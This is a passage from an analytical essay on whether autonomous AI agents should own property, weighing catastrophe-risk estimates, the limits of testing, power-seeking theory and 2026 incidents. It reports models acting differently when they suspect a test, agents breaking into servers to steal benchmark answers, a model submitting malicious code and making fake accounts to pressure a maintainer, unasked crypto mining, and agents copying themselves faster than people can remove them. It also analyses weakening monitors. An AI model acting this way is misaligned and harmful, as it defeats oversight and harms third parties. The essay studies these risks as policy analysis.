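|---|---|---|---|
| Capable system without property | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Capable system with property | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Weak system without property | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
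| Weak system with property | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Allowing ownership halves the risk from the first system and multiplies the risk from the second by five. Salib and Goldstein would question the second case. In their view, an AI that needs only money to become dangerous was never weak, because it could probably get the money by persuading people, making promises or copying itself to other computers. They may be right about some systems, but fraud is easier to detect than lawful saving, and an AI that has to steal may get caught before it has enough.

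The benefit of property also depends on the starting value of a. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attempt is almost certain without rights, so property could reduce a substantially. If better training had already reduced a to 1%, and an attempt had a 10% chance of success, property could remove at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. The case for ownership is therefore strongest for someone who is pessimistic about alignment but thinks misaligned systems will respond sensibly to incentives.

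A limited right to own property might be safer than either extreme. If the capable system could own a modest amount, a might fall to 8% while s rose only to 11%, for a total risk of 0.88%. For the weak system, an a of 12% and an s of 1.5% would give 0.18%, slightly less than with no property at all. Whether such figures are realistic depends on how quickly extra resources raise an AI's chance of success, and on how much it must own before it has too much to lose, which nobody has measured.

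### A precautionary case for legal personhood

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) uses the precautionary principle to argue for giving AI systems a limited form of legal personhood. Autonomous systems may do serious harm for which no developer, operator or user is clearly responsible, and nobody can be certain that they will never be conscious. Brensing concludes that societies should prepare legal arrangements between complete control and complete exclusion before these questions are settled.

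Under the proposal, an AI would act through an operating company with a fixed purpose, inside a holding company that humans control. The operating company could own assets, make contracts and be sued. The holding company would bear ultimate liability, and people could reverse the arrangement if it went wrong. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is in development. Assets in the operating company would give courts something to seize, which might ease the judgment-proof problem, although this supports a minimum level of capital rather than a maximum.

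Reversibility makes the proposal cautious, but it may also weaken the incentive Salib and Goldstein want to create, because an AI has less reason to protect property that humans can take away whenever they like. The arrangement deals better with who pays for damage than with the danger of a takeover.

Supporters of an ownership ban and Brensing both argue from possible serious harm and incomplete evidence, so the precautionary principle alone can't settle which of them is right. Steel's consistency requirement doesn't help the ban's supporters, because the rule used to justify the ban may also be a reason to reject it. If a plausible mechanism for catastrophe is enough to justify restricting ownership, the prisoner's dilemma is arguably a plausible mechanism by which a permanent ban could cause one. This objection applies much less to a spending cap on the firm's present agent, because an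 agent without lasting goals has no reason to rebel against the cap.

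## How likely a catastrophe is and how well anyone can tell

The probabilities of an AI catastrophe quoted so far range from LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% to the 5–10% that Assadi expects even if AI systems have property rights. A perfect safeguard is worth a thousand times as much at 10% as at 0.01%. The disagreement extends beyond a few outspoken people.

### Surveys and forecasts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with wording that varied between respondents. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, argued about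 extinction for months. The institute later brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them about extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
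| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Extinction or collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |

The second row describes one way the outcome in the first row could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Answers also varied widely within each group. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more. Tokson writes that a majority of AI experts do so, but in this survey that is true for only one wording, at 51%.

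Eight weeks of discussion barely changed the views of the worried group or the sceptics. They disagreed partly about timing, since the sceptics put the chance of extinction or a severe fall in population or well-being over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

All these figures are at least three years old, and people answered before agents with wallets were common. Opinion has probably shifted since. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing its development. That doesn't show what a typical researcher thinks. The surveys also leave out smaller catastrophes, such as a market collapse, which may be much more likely than extinction.

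### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of extinction by AI. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid without having seen one hit, because they understand orbits and have data on smaller impacts, but nobody has a tested theory of how AI would cause extinction. The third is personal judgement, which deserves trust if the forecaster has been right about similar questions before.

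Forecasters can hardly build a track record on rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true probability is 0.1%, and none of them happens. That outcome would have had a 37% chance even if the 1% estimates had been correct, so it would not show that they were ten times too high.

When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025, it found no link between accuracy and beliefs about extinction, so accuracy on short-term questions doesn't settle whose extinction forecasts are right either. The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

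Tokson replies that extinction by AI can be split into steps that do have precedents. The first is building an AI more capable than people, and AI already beats people at some games and tests. The second is failing to align it. Tokson cites a program that was told to sort data quickly and deleted the data instead. Companies and human agents also often fail to serve the people they work for. The last step is the extinction of a less capable species. Since humans came to dominate the earth's ecosystems, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI.

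The precedents show that each step is possible, which is enough for the first premise of the argument for limits. They are much less useful for estimating a probability. If each of the three steps could have a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product lies between 0.1% and 73%, a wider range than the medians in the table span. Each probability also has to be conditional on the earlier steps. The second is the probability that developers fail to align an AI that is already more capable than they are, and a data-sorting program provides little evidence about that.

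Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objects that this would invalidate a great many existing laws. The objection seems right, but it doesn't refute their narrower claim, because a legislature may act on a contested belief without treating a survey median as a measure of its probability.

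In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can list the possible disasters from the most advanced AI, which they consider a worse problem than not knowing the probabilities. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like before they test a new drug for it, but AI regulators have no comparable list of harms and tend to infer future dangers from past ones.

Carpenter and colleagues borrow their remedy from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario specifies the Atlanta street corner where a car bomb explodes, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write similarly detailed scenarios of AI disasters and a separate group of underwriters estimate their probability and cost. A scenario for agents might describe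 copies of one model selling the same asset on the same afternoon.

Having one team invent disaster scenarios and a separate team of underwriters assess them should produce better estimates of loss than a survey does, because an underwriter has to work out who would pay for what. The separation also stops the people who invent a scenario from deciding how likely it is. But the underwriters' probabilities for unprecedented events are still judgements, so the calibration problem remains, and disasters that nobody imagines still count as zero.

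### How much testing can show

Developers could try to measure the risk by testing their agents rather than relying on judgement. An agent that fails with probability p on each task has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

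| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures still possible in a billion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The agent may be far safer than the bound, but the tests can't show it. Running three million tests is feasible if each one is a short task on a computer, but not if each one requires a realistic economy in which the agent could cause a crash. Developers therefore test for warning signs, such as using credentials without permission, and somebody still has to estimate how often a warning sign would lead to a catastrophe.

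The rule also assumes that the tests are representative of real use, which is hard to ensure even when looking for failures that have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but it had overlooked a set that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review, and Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

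Three cases in 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. Neither is the failure rate, because the 141,000 came from tests that asked the model to attack computer systems, and most of the 481 million transcripts came from situations where such a break-in could hardly have occurred. An insurer therefore couldn't use either figure to price the risk of a shopping agent.

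A clean record also means only that nobody noticed a failure. If monitors catch a fraction d of failures, the bound rises to 3/(nd), so if they miss nine in ten, it is ten times higher. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

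### Models that suspect a test

Crash tests work because a car behaves the same way in a laboratory as on the road, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before their release and presents results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

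Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. Then only the other 4% of episodes are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. That leaves 120,000 of the three million clean tests, and the bound rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 40,000. Even this bound may be too low, because a model is perhaps least suspicious in dull episodes that offer no chance to do harm.

However, a model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. For three other recent Claude models, the share was between 32% and 36%. If only those 43% were worthless as evidence, the bound would rise from 3/n to about 5.3/n, which is a small loss. But the online writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic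 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Until someone measures this, the true bound could be anywhere from slightly higher than 3/n to too high to be useful.

Tests can raise an estimate of risk more convincingly than they can lower it, because bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it attacked were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model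 writes about simulation.

### METR's review of a low estimate

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, gives the previous rating as "very low". The company's case is a chain of graded claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims, based on experience with earlier models, on deliberately bad training processes, on the training that these models received and on tests of the models themselves. Combining weak evidence is reasonable if the sources would fail for different reasons. But if models can recognise tests, the record of earlier models and the tests of the present ones may miss the same problems. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation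 of its case that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

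The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

Doubt about the methods limits how much reassurance an assessment can give. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high before an assessment that returns "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low and 50% of cases where it is high. A result of "low" then reduces the chance that the risk is high from 10% to about 5.5%. These figures are invented, but any assessment that misses half of high risks can at most halve that chance.

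A risk estimate that assumes AI models have limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need to speed up AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

METR's reviews of a separate danger, that AI will speed up its own development by automating research, show that a low risk rating may rest on little evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from this "very low", based largely on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported the rating. METR had much more access to internal data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk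 Report* (2026), which agreed that the risk from the July models had been low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control.

### Errors in the estimate itself

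Suppose a developer nevertheless presents a careful argument that its agents have only a 1 in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe this year. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why nobody should simply adopt that figure. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

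The developer has estimated only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is sound. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and a catastrophe would then have a 1 in 100 chance, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of 1 in 100,000. The total is about 10,000 times the developer's figure of 1 in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from that possibility. Asking another team to look for errors would therefore help much more than refining the calculation until it gives 1 in a trillion, which would change the total by almost nothing.

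Experts can make a false assumption that better arithmetic would not correct. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, assumed that one isotope of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing to the explosion. It did contribute, and the yield was about two and a half times the prediction.

Ord and colleagues were writing about particle accelerators, and Harvard physicists had unanimously rejected Posner's figure of 1 in 10 million for that case. The physicists may well have been right that no known process could destroy the earth. But the total probability of catastrophe could be far below Posner's figure only if their confidence in the physics was extraordinarily high, or if a catastrophe was very improbable even if they were wrong.

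That last possibility is the weak point when this reasoning is applied to agents. A faulty safety argument doesn't make its conclusion false, so somebody still has to estimate P(X|not A), and the evidence for it is just as poor as before. If that estimate is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100, the total in the example drops to 2 in a billion. The correction is also meant for the output of a model or an argument, so someone whose estimate of 0.01% already allows for the chance of being wrong doesn't need to apply it again.

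Rules that ignore probabilities below a threshold are awkward to apply, because an argument that puts a risk far below the threshold doesn't show that the risk belongs there unless the argument itself is reliable enough.

### Choosing limits without agreeing on the number

Some decisions are the same whichever estimate is right. For four of the estimates above, the table shows how much of the risk a limit would have to remove to be worth its cost. Each estimate is spread evenly over the years it covers, and American lives are valued at the earlier figure of $3.4 quadrillion.

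| Estimate | Expected loss per year | Limit costing $1 billion a year | Limit costing 1% of GDP ($310 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics: 0.12% by 2100 | $53 billion | 1.9% | Never worth it |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | $166 billion | 0.6% | Never worth it |
| AI researchers: 5% in 100 years | $1.7 trillion | 0.06% | 18% |
| Worried group: 20% by 2100 | $9.8 trillion | 0.01% | 3% |

All four groups should accept a limit that costs $1 billion and removes 2% of the risk. Under the two lower estimates, the expensive limit costs more than the entire expected loss, while the worried group should accept it even if it removes only a thirtieth of the risk. The expected-loss argument can therefore justify cheap limits to all four groups, but not expensive ones. It doesn't help at all when people disagree about whether a limit lowers the risk, as Assadi does about an ownership ban.

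The worst-case rule avoids the dispute over probabilities, but it needs a list of possible outcomes, and according to Carpenter and colleagues that list is incomplete. This favours limits that work even if nobody foresaw the particular disaster. For example, a spending cap restricts an agent whatever it plans to buy, while a ban on buying laboratory equipment guards against only one scenario.

Poor measurement weakens the option-value argument, although its supporters often cite uncertainty as a reason to wait. The temporary ownership ban in the earlier example is worthwhile only if the government has more than a 44% chance of discovering whether ownership is harmful, and that chance may well be lower if models recognise the trials. Testing is also a problem for the strong form of the precautionary principle. A developer who must first prove a failure rate below 1 in a million would need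 three million representative tests that the model didn't recognise as tests, so in practice the requirement would amount to a ban.

Limits justified by ordinary losses need far less evidence. The firm's cap pays for itself if the chance of an emptied account is at least 1 in 500 a year. About 1,500 years of independent experience without an emptied account, which 1,500 similar firms could collect in one year, would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the chance is lower than that.

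## Whether access to resources makes autonomous systems more dangerous

The second premise of the argument for limits is that access to resources makes a catastrophe more likely or larger. Knowing the exact probability of an AI catastrophe would not establish this. For ordinary losses, the premise is nearly self-evident, because an agent can empty a company's account only if it can draw on it. For a misaligned system, the premise needs two further claims: that the system would seek more resources than its task requires, and that those resources would help it do harm.

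### A means to almost any goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their designers had given them harmless goals. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

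An agent can use energy, matter and computing power for almost any purpose, so even one with a modest goal may have reason to acquire more. In Bostrom's example, an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources afterwards to keep checking its work. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

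Bostrom accepts that an agent may not find it worthwhile to acquire resources when doing so is difficult or expensive, and that competition with equally powerful agents complicates the argument. Both qualifications apply to the firm's agent, which would have to pay market prices for extra computing power that would hardly improve the flights it books.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the thesis for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They measured the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible goals:

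Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from s, discounted by a factor γ per step. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't influence, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to stay there and take whatever reward it brings. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent destinations has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

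An action that leaves more options open is also more likely to be optimal. Suppose an agent must end up in one of four permanent states, each with a different reward, and one of the states is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other 18. The general theorem applies when the permanent outcomes reachable through one action include a copy of those reachable through another. The first action is then optimal at least as often as the second across all rearrangements of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that in one small example at least three quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die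 immediately.

These theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, so the theorems support the second premise less directly than people sometimes suppose.

### From optimal agents to trained models

A trained model rarely behaves optimally, and it usually sees only part of its environment. The 2022 paper addresses the first difference by extending the result to agents that are not optimal, provided that changing their parameters could redirect them towards other outcomes. A deeper problem is that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues accept in a footnote, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, that this is roughly true of some systems, such as a chess program rewarded for winning, and untrue of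 others. Turner writes on the website turntrout that reward "chisels circuits into the AI". Training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, and the model need not end up pursuing reward itself.

Counting goals also ignores how likely training is to produce each of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and that how it would act under most rearrangements of those values is little evidence of what it will do. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the counting argument, most agents would then choose Dreamland, so developers could make them safe by offering it. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, then the number of states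 is a poor guide to behaviour. This objection seems right, since the number of states depends partly on how a modeller describes the world.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) narrows the count to goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, it proves that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. This is closer to real training, but the conclusion still depends on how probable each remaining goal is.

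Thorstad's broader objection is that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Most people could use the money in a bank vault but don't rob the bank, because they also care about other people and the law. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to value power so much, or people so little, that it was willing to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad doubts that language models are so single-minded, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That refusal is weak evidence, because another model, Claude Mythos 5, gave answers about harm that did not match its behaviour.

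Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence thesis but doubts that it predicts much. One reason is that positions can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that wants to avoid a single outcome prefers the first position, and an agent that wants to bring about a single outcome prefers the second, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

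The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. Put the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and let u be the value the agent expects if it doesn't bid for absolute power. If a bid brings the best outcome with probability s and the worst otherwise, it is worthwhile only when s is greater than u. An agent that expects 0.9 without a bid should make one only if it is more than 90% sure of success, whereas an agent that expects 0.05 should bid if its chance is anything above 5%. Extra resources may raise both s and u, which is why people disagree about whether ownership would make AI systems safer.

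### What models do in tests

Azarm and Wei (2026) found in *SysAdmin* that current models seldom seek power unprompted, at least in the setting they tested. They had seven leading models act as system administrators on a simulated computer network, for a total of 2,800 tasks, and looked for five kinds of behaviour, including self-preservation, resource acquisition and concealment. After they corrected for errors in the automated grading, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5%, depending on the model. When the prompts explicitly called for power-seeking, the test detected it every time. Other failures were more pronounced, such as meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

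A rate near 5% would not be negligible for an agent that does hundreds of tasks a week, though a single episode might not be dangerous. The test can't isolate the effect of resources, because it didn't compare models that had more resources with models that had fewer.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, came closer to such a comparison. In each of 12 simulated worlds, six agents elected a leader and competed for three paid tasks a day over 25 days. The leader assigned the tasks in half the worlds, and a random draw assigned them in the other half. Leaders who assigned the tasks gave more of them to themselves, and inequality rose. But allocation also became more reliable. On average, each world had 2.7 fewer days on which nobody got the work, and the longest period for which an agent went without work fell by 1.5 days. In four further worlds, running out of money no longer had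 any consequences. Agents almost stopped transferring money to one another but kept competing for control of the work, which suggests that agents do not compete for resources only out of need.

### Two thresholds of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* identifies break-even as one of two points at which resources would qualitatively change an agent's situation. At break-even, expected revenue covers operating costs (E[R] ≥ C), and the agent no longer needs a sponsor. The paper mentions a system that costs about $1 an hour to run under certain configurations, or $24 a day. If an agent on such a system earned $14 a day, it would lose $10 a day, so a balance of $5,000 would last 500 days and $50,000 would last almost 14 years. A large enough grant can therefore replace the ability to earn, which is a reason to limit balances as well as income.

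The second condition concerns shutdown. An agent becomes hard to stop when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where the first term is the rate at which new copies appear and the second is the rate at which people remove them. If each copy leads to new copies at a rate of 10% a day and people remove 12% a day, the population halves about every 35 days. If they remove only 8%, it doubles in about the same time. Small populations may die out even then. With independent copies and those rates, a single copy has an 80% chance of leaving no surviving line, while ten copies have only an 11% chance, so early removal is worth much more than late removal.

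Money matters to the second threshold because every copy needs computing power. A spending limit would slow the growth in copies that run on purchased computing power, but not in copies that run on stolen computing power. *Self-Sovereign Agent* also responds to the objection that cloud companies and governments would prevent such agents from persisting, arguing that central control would make them rarer but not impossible. That seems correct, but the expected loss depends on how rare they would be, and the paper doesn't estimate any probability.

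### Whether agents can earn their keep

*Self-Sovereign Agent* reports that in 2025 even the best-performing agent successfully completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work in fields such as 3D modelling and architectural design. At that rate, an agent paid only for successful work would need each payment to cover the cost of 40 attempts on average, compared with four at a success rate of 25%.

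The 2.5% figure is more than a year old and almost certainly too low for current agents. Anthropic has since demonstrated agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler with little human guidance. Such skill doesn't show that an agent can make a profit, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and running costs together. It mentions one agent whose 2,000 blog posts earned about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, a week's operation costs $168, so that agent might just have broken even. It may not be typical, though, because people seldom publicise agents that lose money.

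Zhang and Shang's worlds provide a more controlled comparison because every agent paid for its own upkeep. Across the 12 worlds, the agents earned 944 units of credit from cybersecurity tasks. This covered about a quarter of their daily charges and model calls, which came to about 3,840 units, and they met most of the rest from their starting balances. The researchers set the prices, so the result shows how an agent can fail to support itself, but not how often real agents do.

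An agent may also pass the threshold through luck. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes Terminal of Truths, a chatbot with a wallet that held a novelty cryptocurrency. The chatbot promoted the coin and helped push the value of its holding above $1 million, enough to pay $1 an hour for 114 years. Average earnings are therefore a poor measure of the danger if a few agents with windfalls are enough to cause it.

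Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, argues that competition between agents would lower the price of their work and raise the price of computing power. The more agents there are, the harder it becomes for a typical one to break even by honest work. Fraud might then pay better, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent optimising for revenue could drift towards fraud without anyone intending it.

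### Why cryptocurrency is different

A bank can usually freeze an account and often reverse a mistaken payment. Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency removes these safeguards and so creates new ways for an agent to cause harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

Autonomy means that no central authority can easily stop or undo an agent's transactions. Anonymity makes it hard to connect a transaction with a particular agent, or even to tell whether an agent or a person made it. Automaticity comes from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that pay out once certain conditions are met. These contracts let strangers supply an agent without trusting it, and perhaps without knowing that their customer is software. In Marino and Juels's main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings and the agent starts a pyramid scheme. The scheme could keep attracting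 victims after someone shut the agent down.

The three features make a given sum harder to trace or recover and easier to spend on outside help, but they don't give an agent more money. The type of account may therefore matter more than the balance. Marino and Juels acknowledge that many exchanges have to identify their customers, that issuers of some digital currencies can freeze funds, and that public transaction records sometimes expose the people behind them. They also expect some agents without wallets to learn to obtain them, in which case a ban on providing wallets would not be enough.

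### Four incidents from 2026

In the clearest case of harm from granted resources, reported by Marino and Juels, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip somebody $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. The agent did not break into anything or need any unusual ability. It could lose the money only because it had been given a wallet, and a smaller balance would have limited the loss. Granted money can also attract thieves. In an earlier case, an attacker manipulated an agent called AIxbt into sending about $100,000.

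Money played no visible part in the second incident. Pearson describes how OpenAI agents, working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July, left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. This fits the convergence thesis fairly well, because the agents gained access to someone else's servers as a means to an unrelated goal, a high score. They needed computing power to run, but they took the access that did the damage without being given it, so a lack of money would not have stopped them.

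The size of the agent's budget was probably also irrelevant in the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the portal in June and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The harm was that the agent gained access nobody had granted, so tighter control of credentials might have mattered more than a limit on its budget.

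The fourth case occurred in July, during a UK AI Security Institute test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off. The internet access increased the danger, since the model could not have reached a real project without it. But the resource granted was a connection rather than money, and the model created the accounts itself.

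A limit on money would have helped in only one of the four cases. Four cases are too few to estimate a proportion, and two of them arose from cybersecurity tests, where money has little use. Agents that trade or run businesses would presumably fail in other ways. Still, the cases suggest that limiting only money would miss several resources that have mattered so far.

### Resources granted and resources taken

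Limits on the resources people grant an agent work best against mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point, because an agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to evade the limits. They work least well against a system that is willing and able to steal.

Marino and Juels mention an agent under development at Alibaba that began to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, using computing power meant for its assigned work. A limit on what the agent could run might have prevented this, but a cap on payments would not have.

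Giving money to an agent that is willing to steal can still make it more dangerous, because every theft carries a risk of discovery. Suppose an agent needs a certain sum to do serious harm and would have to commit 20 thefts to get it. If somebody gives it half the sum, it needs to commit only ten. The table shows its chance of completing all the thefts without being caught, assuming that the risks are independent.

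| Chance of discovery per theft | No grant, 20 thefts | Half the sum granted, 10 thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 90% |
| 10% | 12% | 35% |
| 30% | 0.08% | 2.8% |

Withholding the grant helps more when discovery is more likely. It cuts the agent's chance of success by about two thirds at a 10% chance of discovery and by 97% at 30%, but hardly at all when discovery is very unlikely. Limits on what agents may own therefore work best alongside good detection of theft and fraud. The calculation assumes that the agent has to steal little by little. If a single stolen password gives access to everything it needs, withholding the grant doesn't lower its chance of success, and protecting the password matters much more than limiting the agent's funds.

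## Whether limits hold and what they cost

A limit prevents a loss only if it stops the system in time. The longest record of success and failure comes from automated trading.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices, already down about 4% on bad news from Europe, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of their findings. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm sold them in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once before taken more than five hours to sell that many, partly by hand.

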